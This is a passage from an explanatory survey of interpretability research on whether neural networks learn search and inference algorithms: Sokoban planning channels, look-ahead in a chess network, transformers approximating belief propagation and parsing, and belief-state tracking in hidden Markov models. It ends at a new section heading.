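| At the start | on | | | | on |
| After one update | on | on | | on | on |
| After two updates | on | on | on | on | on |

Taufeeque and colleagues call these plan extension kernels. Other kernels turn corners by passing activity from, say, the "push right" channel to the "push down" channel on the next square. The turning kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so a route continues straight unless something stops it. The real channels hold graded values rather than being just on or off. Each direction has several channels in different layers, so a route can grow by several squares within one move.

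An extension filter on its own would extend paths through walls and past targets. Other filters prevent this by putting negative numbers into the path channels at those squares. The network has therefore learned some of the game's rules, namely where a push moves a box and which pushes are impossible, without being taught them directly.

A box may also have to cross the same square twice in different directions. The network handles this by using short-term channels for the next ten or so steps and long-term channels for later ones. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier push is over, then moves it to the short-term channel.

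### Suppressing bad routes

The filters that extend a route can also delete it. A negative number at a wall spreads along the route just as a positive one does, and cancels the values on the squares that led there.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process in a large test level. A route growing backwards from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the filters for going straight are stronger. It hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative activity then spread back along the route towards the junction, weakening the first choice enough for the other branch to grow and meet the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activity at the second wall to be positive, the network never backtracked, and its plan went straight through the wall.

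They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which a planned square next to a square with a negative number suddenly lost more than half its activity. Making the negative number positive kept the planned square active in 85.1 per cent of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent for the short-term ones. They point out that negative numbers in the short-term channels also serve other purposes, and they didn't filter those cases out. So the account of backtracking is convincing for distant plans but incomplete for imminent moves.

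The network also has to choose between routes that both work. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so a small lead grows until only one direction stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, the network settled on one within two steps. When the researchers removed the filters connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

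Researchers can also steer the player by overwriting the path channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the network choose a different next move at 10,000 moments of play. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, against 82.5 per cent for edits based on a probe. Editing the player's channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time, against 20.7 per cent for probe-based edits. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probe-based edits did worse because the probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits to the player's channels worked less often than edits to the box-movement channels partly because the player's channels only matter when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

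### Local rules that add up to a plan

Each extension filter is a heuristic that uses information from only a few neighbouring squares, and it is often wrong until other filters correct it. No part of the known mechanism keeps a list of routes and chooses which to try next, as the controller of a textbook search does.

Together, however, the filters meet Bush and colleagues' criteria for planning. They write a proposed route into the path channels, and later updates read it and lengthen, weaken or replace it before the network acts. The route is therefore an intermediate result, like the carried 1 in column addition.

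Because the network builds its plan locally, it still has some odd preferences. It usually chooses the shorter of two routes because that one connects first, but nothing in the network appears to measure length. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one.

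Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers repair one of the network's failures. Activity fades as a route gets longer, and the network had trained only on small boards. It could solve a zigzag level up to 15 by 15 but failed on larger versions. Multiplying the weights that maintain the channels by 1.2 let it solve the level up to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers could leave the plan stuck in a loop, with the activity on other squares changing at random. This repair is some of the best evidence for the account, because it follows from the mechanism and would be hard to guess without it.

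The same structures appeared in four more networks trained from different random starts. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied probes for the player's moves to other recurrent Sokoban networks and found that shallower networks do less planning within each move but catch up over the next few moves. Shallower and deeper networks had almost the same solve rates. This is consistent with the network extending its plan whenever it has time to update it.

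The account leaves 21 of the 96 channels unlabeled and doesn't explain how the network decides to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can make the network switch plans for no apparent reason. Taufeeque and colleagues still conclude that the network pursues a goal through internal reasoning, but the filters alone don't establish this.

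### Looking ahead in chess

Chess programs usually search many lines of play with explicit code. Leela Chess Zero does this too, but its neural network can choose a move in a single forward pass, and the network alone is rated above 2,600 on the site Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether this network looks ahead internally. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it represents each of the 64 squares as a token.

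They collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, information about h4 should affect its choice before any piece has moved there.

The chess network does look ahead. Replacing its layer 10 activations at the square of the third move, h4 in the example, with those from a slightly altered board cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. When the same was done to other squares one at a time, the largest drop was 0.55, excluding the first move's square and the altered one. One attention head often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single attention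 weight, out of about 1.5 million, to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

This is look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines, and they can't say what procedure it follows. They also chose puzzles that are hard to solve just by judging the current position, so the results don't show how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends this work and reports that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though its look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

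*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles that the Leela network "forgets", meaning that an intermediate layer favours the solution but the final output does not. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead in these cases. If that is right, finding a search-like mechanism inside a network doesn't guarantee that the mechanism determines the move, and the Leela network sometimes follows general preferences about which moves look good instead of its look-ahead.

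## Belief propagation on trees

Inference on a tree has a single correct computation, belief propagation, which specifies every message along the way. Researchers can therefore check a network against it number by number. They had no such computation for Sokoban or chess.

### The algorithm with numbers

In the earlier example, snow fell on one night in five and could delay the morning train. Suppose it can also close the school. Snow is the parent variable, and the train and the school are its children.

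| | After snow | Without snow |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the train is late | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Probability that the school is closed | 0.60 | 0.05 |

One morning the train is late and the school is closed. The algorithm works out the probability of snow in three steps:

1. Each child sends its parent a message, which lists how probable the observation is for each state of the parent. The train sends (0.70, 0.10) and the school sends (0.60, 0.05).
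2. The parent multiplies the messages together with its own starting probabilities. For snow this gives 0.2 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.084, and for no snow 0.8 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.004.
3. The parent normalises, dividing each number by their total of 0.088. The probability of snow is about 95 per cent.

If the school is open instead, it sends (0.40, 0.95), and the same steps give 42 per cent.

The algorithm can also predict the state of an unobserved child. If the train is late and the state of the school is unknown, the parent combines its starting probabilities with the train's message alone. This gives 0.14 for snow and 0.08 for no snow, or 64 and 36 per cent after normalising. The parent sends these probabilities to the school, where the probability of closure is 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.05, or 40 per cent. It was 16 per cent before the news about the train.

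In a larger tree the children have children of their own, and each variable may have more than two values. Let M(a, b, c) be the probability that a parent with value a has a left child b and a right child c. The equations are then:

up(a) ∝ sum over b and c of M(a, b, c) · up_left(b) · up_right(c)

down_left(b) ∝ sum over a and c of M(a, b, c) · down(a) · up_right(c)

marginal(x) ∝ up(x) · down(x)

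The sign ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The right child's equation mirrors the left child's. The leaves are the variables at the bottom of the tree. An observed leaf sends up 1 for its actual value and 0 for the others, and a hidden leaf sends the same number for every value. The root's downward message is its starting distribution. One pass up the tree and one pass down are enough to compute all the messages.

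### A language of sixteen symbols

In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (2024), Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences generated by such a tree. The root is one of four symbols. It produces a pair of symbols, each of those produces another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols in a row. The transformers receive only this last row as input.

Four symbols can form 16 ordered pairs. Each symbol can produce four of them, some much more often than others, and no two symbols can produce the same pair. So anyone who knows the rules can work back up from the bottom row to the root with certainty.

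The researchers could also reduce the long-range structure with a filtering parameter, k. When k is 0, the tree is complete. When k is 2, the generator draws the four symbols two levels below the root separately instead of in linked pairs. Each symbol has the same probabilities given the root as in the full tree, and it then generates four symbols of the sequence as usual. The sequence therefore consists of four blocks of four symbols that are linked only through the root. When k is 4, each of the 16 symbols in the sequence depends only on the root. Belief propagation has a matching version for each k.

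Each network learned one of two tasks. In root classification, it had to name the root. In the masked-symbol task, it had to predict one hidden symbol from the other 15. This is the same kind of inference as predicting the school from the train, and even a perfect method sometimes gets it wrong because the tree grows at random. The main networks had four layers, one for each level of the tree, with one attention head per layer.

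### Evidence that the network approximates the algorithm

Given enough data, the networks matched belief propagation's accuracy on both tasks. They also matched it on kinds of trees they hadn't trained on. A network trained with k = 2 has learned that the blocks of four are linked only through the root. That assumption is wrong on complete trees, and belief propagation loses a predictable amount of accuracy there if it makes the same assumption. In root classification, the networks lost the same amount. The accuracies also matched when networks trained on complete trees were tested on filtered ones. These results are better evidence that the networks use belief propagation than high accuracy on familiar data is. Belief propagation with the wrong assumption is no longer the best method, so a network using a different method would probably reach a different accuracy. But two methods can have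 the same average accuracy and still be wrong on different sequences.

For individual predictions, Garnier-Brun and colleagues compared the probabilities that the networks assigned to each symbol with the exact marginals. The two were close, even though training only showed the networks which symbol was correct, never how probable it was. The researchers count this as strong evidence that the networks perform exact inference. It may be weaker evidence than they suggest, because the training loss is lowest, on average, when a network outputs the true probabilities. Any method that learned the task well would therefore match the marginals on familiar data.

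The researchers also tested the masked-symbol network on unfamiliar sequences, which were strings of 16 symbols chosen uniformly at random. Belief propagation is exact on these too, because each string has exactly one possible tree. The network's probabilities still correlated strongly with the exact ones, but with more scatter. Memorisation can't explain the correlation, since there are about 4.3 billion possible strings and the network trained on 262,144. The scatter suggests that part of what the network learned works well only for the sequences that the tree usually produces.

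The attention maps of the masked-symbol networks, which show how much each position draws on every other, matched the structure of the tree. With k = 4, where neighbouring symbols have no special link, attention was nearly uniform. With k = 3 it concentrated on nearest neighbours, and as k fell further it formed larger blocks, similar in size to the linked blocks in the data. In networks trained on complete trees, the early layers connected close neighbours and later layers connected wider blocks, the same order in which belief propagation moves up the tree. The maps were less tidy for root classification, where the output draws on all 16 positions and the network can divide the computation among them in many ways.

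The researchers then trained probes to predict a symbol's hidden ancestors from the vector at that symbol's position. After layer n, the probes could recover ancestors up to about n levels above the symbol and did worse on higher ones. Finding a grandparent requires all four symbols in its block, so the position must have collected information from the other three. The probes were small neural networks and could have done part of the computation themselves. But the probes for every layer had the same training data, and they could recover the higher ancestors only from the deeper layers. In networks trained on filtered data, the probes recovered ancestors only up to the level of the cut.

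The networks learned short-range structure first. Early in training, a network's predictions were closest to the version of belief propagation for k = 4, which ignores every link except those to the root. They then moved towards the versions for k = 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. Heavily filtered data lacks the longer links, so as the network learned them, its accuracy on that data fell to the level of belief propagation that wrongly assumes they exist.

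None of these experiments changed the network's internal state, so they don't show whether the network uses the ancestors that the probes can read.

The match between layers and levels also depends partly on the researchers' choice of four layers. Shallower networks could reach the best possible accuracy on root classification too. Three-layer networks did about as well as four-layer ones, and only one-layer networks needed far more data. A three-layer network can't process four levels at one level per layer, so it must combine some steps.

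### Doing without the downward pass

If each layer performed one step of belief propagation, the masked-symbol task would require eight layers, four to pass messages up the tree and four to pass them down. To show that four layers can be enough, Garnier-Brun and colleagues hand-designed a transformer that never passes messages down.

In the snow example, this design would start from the unchecked school. It keeps two sets of probabilities, 0.60 for closed and 0.40 for open if it snowed, and 0.05 and 0.95 if it didn't. When it receives the information about snow, it multiplies the first set by 0.14 and the second by 0.08, then adds them to get 0.088 for closed and 0.132 for open. Dividing by the total gives a 40 per cent chance that the school is closed, the same answer as before.

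In the full tree, each position holds a table T(a, x) with the support for leaf value x if the ancestor at the current level has value a. Each layer moves the table up one level:

T_new(g, x) ∝ sum over a and c of M(g, a, c) · T(a, x) · up(c)

Here g is the next ancestor up and c is the sibling of a. Attention fetches the sibling's message from the other branch, and the MLP does the multiplication. At the top, summing over the root's values gives the marginal of the masked leaf. The table needs 16 numbers per position, while an ordinary message needs four. The table and everything else the design stores take up 28 of the 128 entries in each vector, so the trained network has plenty of room for them.

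The researchers say their design isn't an exact explanation of what the trained network computes. They kept information about positions separate from information about symbols to make the design readable, but nothing in training forces a network to do that. The design also multiplies using neurons that square their input, while a network of ReLU neurons can only approximate squares by joining straight segments from many neurons. If the trained network does this, it computes each message with many neurons that are each useful over a limited range, much like the thin slices in modular addition. The researchers didn't examine individual neurons, so what the 2,048 in each layer do remains unexplained.

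The design also shows that outputs reveal little about procedure, because two passes and a single pass with a table give identical answers. The same problem affects a stronger claim in the preprint *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026), that training finds the weights for belief propagation. The preprint proves that, for any tree, there are weights with which a transformer computes the exact marginals after enough repeated passes. It also reports that a trained model came within 0.00075 of the correct probabilities, on average, for graphs it had never seen, but a network using a different procedure could match them as closely.

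### When the tree itself is unknown

In the 16-symbol language, positions 1 and 2 always share a parent. Sentences in natural language have no such fixed tree. In "I saw him with the binoculars", the last three words can describe the seeing or the man, and each reading has its own tree. Working out a sentence's tree is called parsing.

A probabilistic context-free grammar is a set of rules, each with a probability, for replacing a category such as "sentence" with smaller ones such as "noun phrase" and "verb phrase" until only words remain. For such grammars the counterpart of belief propagation is the inside-outside algorithm. Its upward half computes the probability that category A produces words i to j:

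inside(A, i, j) = sum over B, C and k of P(A → B C) · inside(B, i, k) · inside(C, k+1, j)

This is the upward message with an added sum over every position k where the phrase could split in two. The outside half corresponds to the downward messages and covers the rest of the sentence.

*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) proved that this algorithm is the best possible predictor of masked words in text generated by such a grammar, so learning it would help a network predict them. The paper also describes a transformer that runs the algorithm. For an English grammar with about 1,600 categories and sentences of 25 words, it needs around 50 layers with 1,600 attention heads each. BERT, a language model trained on masked words, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Keeping only the frequent categories and compressing them cut the heads to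 15 per layer, but lowered the F1 score for recovering phrases in real sentences from 79 to 71 out of 100. The compressed design still needs about 50 layers, so a model of BERT's size can't be running the algorithm step by step.

They trained models of this type on artificial text generated from the English grammar, so that the meaning of the text could not reveal its sentence structure. A linear probe recovered the trees with an F1 of 71, against 82 for the inside-outside algorithm and less than 41 for probes on the input vectors. They also trained probes to predict the marginals of phrases. For two-word phrases, the correlation with the exact values was 0.93 with a small neural probe and 0.88 with a linear one. For ten-word phrases, it was 0.77 and 0.51. The neural version of the tree probe was also better at learning random labels, so some of its advantage probably comes from the probe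 itself. The models contain information that the algorithm would compute, but much less of it for long phrases than for short ones.

Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Approximating CKY with Transformers* (2023). CKY is a related algorithm that returns the most probable tree. On English news text, a transformer that predicted trees directly scored 95.6, about the same as a parser that ran CKY on top of a transformer, and it was twice as fast. But human annotators produced the correct trees for that text, and a network could learn to imitate them without anything like CKY. So the researchers generated random grammars, for which CKY defines the correct tree, and made them increasingly ambiguous by adding rules. They added training sentences until performance stopped improving, at about 200,000.

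| Rules in the grammar | Ambiguity (entropy of the tree, given the sentence) | F1, standard transformer | F1, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| 400 | 3.99 | 87.9 | 91.1 |
| 800 | 9.74 | 74.8 | 81.8 |

A network that ran CKY would score close to 100 in every row. The networks' trees were also less probable than CKY's, by a margin that grew with ambiguity, so ties between equally good trees don't explain the decline. The best variant reused the same weights in every layer and computed its answer from gradients, as CKY can. Making the design more like the algorithm therefore helped, but the network still fell short of it. Khalighinejad and colleagues conclude that the networks weren't doing anything like CKY, though they accept that other designs or training methods might do better.

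The two studies are compatible. A network can hold rough probabilities for many phrases, which a probe can detect, and still choose the wrong tree when several are almost equally likely. An approximation that is accurate enough to predict masked words may be too coarse to pick the best tree.

Later work by Allen-Zhu and Li gave more support to the idea that transformers parse. According to *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026), they found that networks the size of GPT-2 learned to generate almost perfect sentences from complex, ambiguous grammars. Some of the networks' attention heads gathered information at phrase boundaries and combined the parts into larger phrases, from the bottom up. This doesn't overturn the result about CKY, because generating valid sentences is a different task from finding the most probable tree.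 *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) constructs transformers that work on many phrases in parallel, so the number of steps they need to parse a sentence grows only logarithmically with its length. It also warns that showing what a transformer could compute doesn't show what trained ones do.

### Learning to find the tree

In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) designed grammars in which each symbol produces either two or three others. As a result, position no longer determines which symbols belong together. The string "abc" might be one group of three, or the group "ab" followed by the start of another group.

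Parley and colleagues propose that networks learn the rules from local statistics. If two different pairs of neighbouring symbols predict the root in the same way, they probably have the same parent, and a network can treat them alike. It can then repeat the process one level up. Parley and colleagues used an algorithm built on this idea to predict how the amount of training data should grow with the number of rules and symbols, and both transformers and convolutional networks followed the prediction. They also cite earlier work on fixed trees in which learning became virtually impossible once the rules were tuned to remove the correlations between symbol pairs and the root. So a network may find something close to the exact algorithm only when the data contain such correlations at every level.

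*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) probed transformers trained to predict the last symbol of such a sentence. The grammar had three levels, with eight symbols at each, and allowed 1,872 tree shapes. In the test sentences, every symbol split into three, a shape that only about one in 8,000 training sentences had.

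The loss fell in stages, and Parley could calculate the loss at most of them in advance. At first the network used only the last few symbols and couldn't tell a true group of three from a pair with an unrelated symbol before it. By Parley's formula, its uncertainty was then equivalent to a choice between about 3.4 equally likely symbols. Once it recognised that the preceding three symbols also formed a group, it could tell that the last group was a true one, which reduced the choice to about two. In the later stages it used the higher levels of the grammar. At each stage, a probe became able to read the hidden symbol that the improvement required.

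In networks with 6 or 12 layers, the most abstract hidden symbol became readable around the middle layer, and the prediction of the last symbol then improved steadily through the second half. Parley interprets this as an upward pass followed by a downward one. Networks trained only on the fixed tree had no such second stage. With three layers for the tree's three levels, the best prediction from each level of rules was available right after the corresponding layer, much as in the four-layer networks of Garnier-Brun and colleagues. When the tree varied, three-layer networks never reached the best possible loss, even with wider vectors and around ten million training steps. Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum. Six-layer networks trained more reliably, and twelve-layer networks did no better than six-layer ones.

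The evidence for the upward pass is stronger than for the downward pass. In the first half, the probes read specific hidden symbols, but in the second half they measured only the quality of the final prediction, which a network could improve without computing outside probabilities. The grammar was also ambiguous only locally, so someone who knew all its rules could almost always find a single valid tree for a complete sentence. Parley's networks therefore didn't face the kind of ambiguity that the transformers of Khalighinejad and colleagues failed to handle, where a sentence has many possible complete trees.

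## Tracking a hidden state with a transformer

Belief propagation on a tree can use all the evidence at once, but evidence often arrives in sequence, and a predictor then has to revise its estimate after every observation. The standard model for this is the hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a few states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. Each move depends only on the current state, and the probabilities never change.

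Several of the studies below use a small family of these models called Mess3. Each has three states, A, B and C, paired with the tokens a, b and c. Two probabilities define a member of the family. At each step, x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, and α is the probability of emitting the token paired with the resulting state. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the process stays in the same state 70 per cent of the time. After landing in A, it emits token a 60 per cent of the time, and b and c 20 per cent each.

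### Exact updating

An observer who knows these probabilities can keep a belief state, a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. Each token z has a matrix T(z), whose entries are the probabilities of moving from one state to another and emitting z on arrival. To update, the observer multiplies the belief by the matrix for the observed token and then normalises:

new belief = belief · T(z) / (sum of the entries of belief · T(z))

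This is message passing along a chain, with the messages running only forwards. For the settings above, the matrix for token a is:

| T(a) | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| From B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| From C | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

Before any token arrives, each state has probability one third. After one a, the belief is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). If a second a follows, the entry for A becomes 0.60 × 0.42 + 0.20 × 0.09 + 0.20 × 0.09 = 0.288, and the corresponding sums for B and C are each 0.052. The total, 0.392, is the probability the observer assigned to another a before seeing it. Dividing each entry by this total gives a belief of about 73 per cent for A and 13 per cent each for B and C.

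### The belief inside the network

A transformer trained to predict the next token is not given the hidden states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such a transformer represents the beliefs anyway. A belief over three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that Mess3 sequences produce form an intricate fractal in this triangle, and this pattern is unlikely to appear in a network by accident.

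The researchers trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and fitted a linear map from its final 64-number vectors to the exact beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the fitted map sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the flexibility of a map with 64 inputs can't explain the result.

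They also tested a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Some of its belief states predict the same next token but different later ones, and the network represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations tracked distances between the exact belief states (R² = 0.95) far better than they tracked distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). But no single layer contained the complete belief state, and the researchers found it only by joining the vectors from all the layers.

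Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task doesn't require linear beliefs. They also acknowledge that they hadn't tested whether their networks use the beliefs, or whether any circuit updates them.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) edited a transformer's beliefs to test whether it uses them. The sequences came from two interacting processes, one derived from Mess3, and the transformer stored its belief about each in separate directions. When the researchers replaced the belief about one process with the belief from another sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to what exact updating gives for the edited beliefs. Partial replacements gave intermediate predictions, so the beliefs do affect this network's output. Predictions for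 some other processes they tried couldn't be steered effectively in this way.

### Why attention adds

Exact updating is limited in the same way as replaying an Othello game, because each belief must be computed from the previous one, but a single layer computes all positions at once.

Extra layers help because a product of four matrices can be computed by multiplying two pairs and then multiplying the results, the same doubling used in path merging on graphs. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (2024) proves that L layers can be enough for sequences of at least 2^L tokens (at least 32 tokens for five layers). In its experiments, transformers needed a depth that grew roughly with the logarithm of the sequence length for structured hidden Markov models, while a fixed depth was enough at any length for randomly generated ones.

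In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and examined the vectors after attention and again after the MLP. The vectors after the MLP reproduced the exact belief fractal. The vectors after attention formed a different fractal, which the researchers derived from the constraints of attention.

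An attention head can only add up contributions from earlier positions, and each contribution depends on the token at that position alone. The best use of such a head is to start from the belief held before any evidence and add a separate correction for each token:

r = π + sum over s from 1 to d of (b(s) · T^(d−s) − π)

Here d is the current position and π is the starting belief. The vector b(s) is what an exact observer would believe after seeing only the token at position s; the paper writes it as πT^{|z}. T is the sum of the three token matrices, and multiplying by it carries a belief one step forward without new evidence. In Mess3, each such step shrinks the difference from π by a factor of 1 − 3x, so the formula becomes:

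r = π + sum over s of (1 − 3x)^(d−s) · (b(s) − π)

When x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so a token's correction fades to 55 per cent after one step, 30 per cent after two and 17 per cent after three.

In the sequence a, b, token a initially raises the belief in A by 0.267 and lowers the beliefs in B and C by 0.133 each. When b arrives, these effects have shrunk to 0.147 and 0.073. Token b raises the belief in B by 0.267 and lowers the other two by 0.133 each. Added to a starting belief of one third in each state, these changes give about 35 per cent for A, 53 for B and 13 for C, while exact updating gives 32, 51 and 17.

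The trained attention heads matched this recipe closely. The vectors they moved fell into three clusters, one per token, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. The attention weights barely depended on the token at a position and shrank with distance as powers of 0.55. The formula also predicted the directions of the token embeddings, but with the wrong sign for the first two positions, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why.

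The theory also correctly predicted that the corrections alternate in sign when x is above one third, because 1 − 3x is then negative. At x = 0.5, for example, the process never stays in the same state, so evidence that it was in A one step ago counts against A now. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't alternate the sign of its corrections. Networks with one head learned a distorted version of the beliefs, while those with two used the heads to push in opposite directions and recovered the right geometry.

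### What the sum gets wrong

The additive formula gives every token a fixed correction, however much the other tokens have already established. Exact updating multiplies, so the effect of a token depends on the current belief. The two methods agree after one token and drift apart when evidence repeats or conflicts. For x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the rounded beliefs in A, B and C are:

| Tokens seen | Exact belief (per cent) | Additive formula (per cent) |
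|---|---|---|
| a | 60, 20, 20 | 60, 20, 20 |
| a, a | 73, 13, 13 | 75, 13, 13 |
| a, b | 32, 51, 17 | 35, 53, 13 |
| A long run of a | 82, 9, 9 | 93, 4, 4 |
| A long run of a, then b | 43, 43, 14 | 53, 44, 4 |

In a long run of a's, the exact belief in A levels off at 82 per cent, because each new a only offsets the chance that the process has since left A. The additive formula gives every a full weight and reaches 93 per cent. When a b then appears, the exact calculation makes A and B equally likely, but the formula still gives A the higher probability.

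If the tokens are more informative, the formula can give probabilities below 0 or above 100 per cent. With α = 0.9, two a's in a row give A 121 per cent and B and C about minus 11 per cent each. For x = 0.15, this happens when α is above about 0.63 or below about 0.18. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the vectors after attention matched the formula best for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and deviated gradually outside that range. This may be connected to the formula's impossible probabilities, but the researchers left the deviations for later work.

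The network therefore needs another step, which the MLP performs. The MLP processes each position separately, but after attention each position holds a sum over all the earlier tokens. The MLP can learn to map 93 back to 82 and 53 back to 43, stretching some regions of the triangle and compressing others until the points lie where exact updating would put them.

### The part without a formula

The MLP's step hasn't been explained. Piotrowski and colleagues describe it as a continuous nonlinear warping and show that the result matches the exact beliefs, but they give no equation for it and leave a full account to future work. They also didn't analyze the MLP's individual neurons. If each of the 256 neurons bends the map over a small region of the triangle, the step is made of many narrow rules. It could also have a short description that nobody has found.

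The MLP's step is important because it turns an addition into something close to Bayes' rule. The network may also represent more than beliefs. A belief over three states needs only two dimensions, but at x = 0.15 and α = 0.6 the two main directions held only 89 per cent of the variance after attention and 77 per cent at the end. The evidence for the account also comes from comparing predicted and observed geometry. The researchers didn't edit the sum after attention to test whether the final belief changed as the theory predicts.

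A simpler task shows how the last step might be explained. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, trained 45 very small transformers on groups of three shuffled tokens, one for a cause and two for its effects. The snow example has the same structure, with the train and the school as effects. If each effect matches its cause 80 per cent of the time, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 on the cause's value, two that agree give 16 to 1, and two that disagree cancel out.

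In that network, attention combines the tokens into a single coordinate that represents which value the evidence favours. The final layer normalisation, the rescaling step before the output, then turns this coordinate into an approximate probability, partly by encoding how many tokens the network has processed. When the researchers altered these representations, the outputs changed as Bayes' rule predicts. The method also worked, with larger errors, on combinations of effects that the networks weren't trained on.

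Adding works much better here because the hidden variable never changes, so the log-odds from independent evidence add up exactly. In Mess3 the state can move between observations, and no simple sum over tokens is exact. The explanation of the smaller network is encouraging, but it can't simply be transferred to the MLP in Mess3.

### Nearly exact outputs

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) make the stronger claim that small transformers can perform exact Bayesian inference. In one test, they generated a new random hidden Markov model, with five states and five possible tokens, for every training sequence. Each sequence opened with a header describing that model's probabilities. The transformer had to read the probabilities from the header and apply them, whereas a network trained on Mess3 can store one fixed set in its weights.

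The network had nine layers and 2.68 million parameters and trained on sequences of 20 observations. The researchers measured the uncertainty of its predictions as entropy, in bits, and compared it with the entropy from exact updating. Five equally likely options have an entropy of 2.32 bits. They then tested the same network on sequences 1.5 and 2.5 times as long. They also trained a version with no attention in the top two layers.

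| Observations | Average error, full network (bits) | Relative to training length | Average error without late attention (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 1 | 0.00157 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 167 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 384 | 1.79 |

Within the training length, the match is very close. Beyond it, the error is hundreds of times larger but still small in absolute terms. Agarwal and colleagues report that the error grows smoothly, with no jump at position 20, and call this "strong evidence of a position-independent recursive algorithm".

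The averages suggest that the error rises sharply after position 20. A transformer that predicts each token from earlier ones should do as well on the first 20 observations of a longer sequence as on a sequence of 20. If so, nearly all the error at length 30 comes from the last ten positions, which average about 0.037 bits, some 500 times the error before them. By the same reasoning, positions 31 to 50 average about 0.053 bits. An algorithm that repeats one step at every position shouldn't get so much worse just past the length it was trained on.

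The network could fail on longer sequences even if it learned a sound updating procedure. It learned a separate vector for each position, and training on sequences of 20 observations leaves the later vectors untrained, so they might disturb the procedure. The test can't distinguish this from a procedure fitted to 20 positions, so it is better evidence of how far the method extends than of what the method is.

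The very small error also depends on the set-up. In the paper's comparison of architectures, a transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on this task, about 650 times the headline figure. Mamba, which doesn't use attention, did better, with an error of 0.024 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues state that their claim concerns "the input-output function the transformer computes". The evidence for this narrower claim is good. Two predictions can have the same entropy and still differ, so the researchers also compared the full distributions at length 20 and found them very close. Relabelling the hidden states made almost no difference to the error, as expected under Bayes' rule.

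Matching an algorithm's outputs closely is only weak evidence that a network runs that algorithm, though. In the hidden Markov model Mess3 with x = 0.15, the correction for a token ten steps back has shrunk to about a four-hundredth of its original size. A network that ignored all older tokens would therefore make nearly the same predictions as one that updated a belief from the start. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (Hao, Ye et al., 2025) proves a more general result. If the tokens distinguish the hidden states well enough, a fixed window of recent tokens predicts almost as well as the whole history, and the error shrinks exponentially as the window grows. The paper also reports that the lower layers of a 16-layer transformer picked up the nearest tokens, and higher layers picked up more distant ones.

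Agarwal and colleagues found that removing a single head in the first layer badly damaged their networks' predictions, and that the version without late attention broke down on long sequences. Probes suggested that attention mostly moves information and the MLPs do most of the numerical updating. This agrees with the Mess3 findings, but it also puts most of the Bayesian arithmetic in the components that are hardest to describe. The probes show where an estimate of the uncertainty improves, but not the equation that improves it.

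### Pre-trained language models

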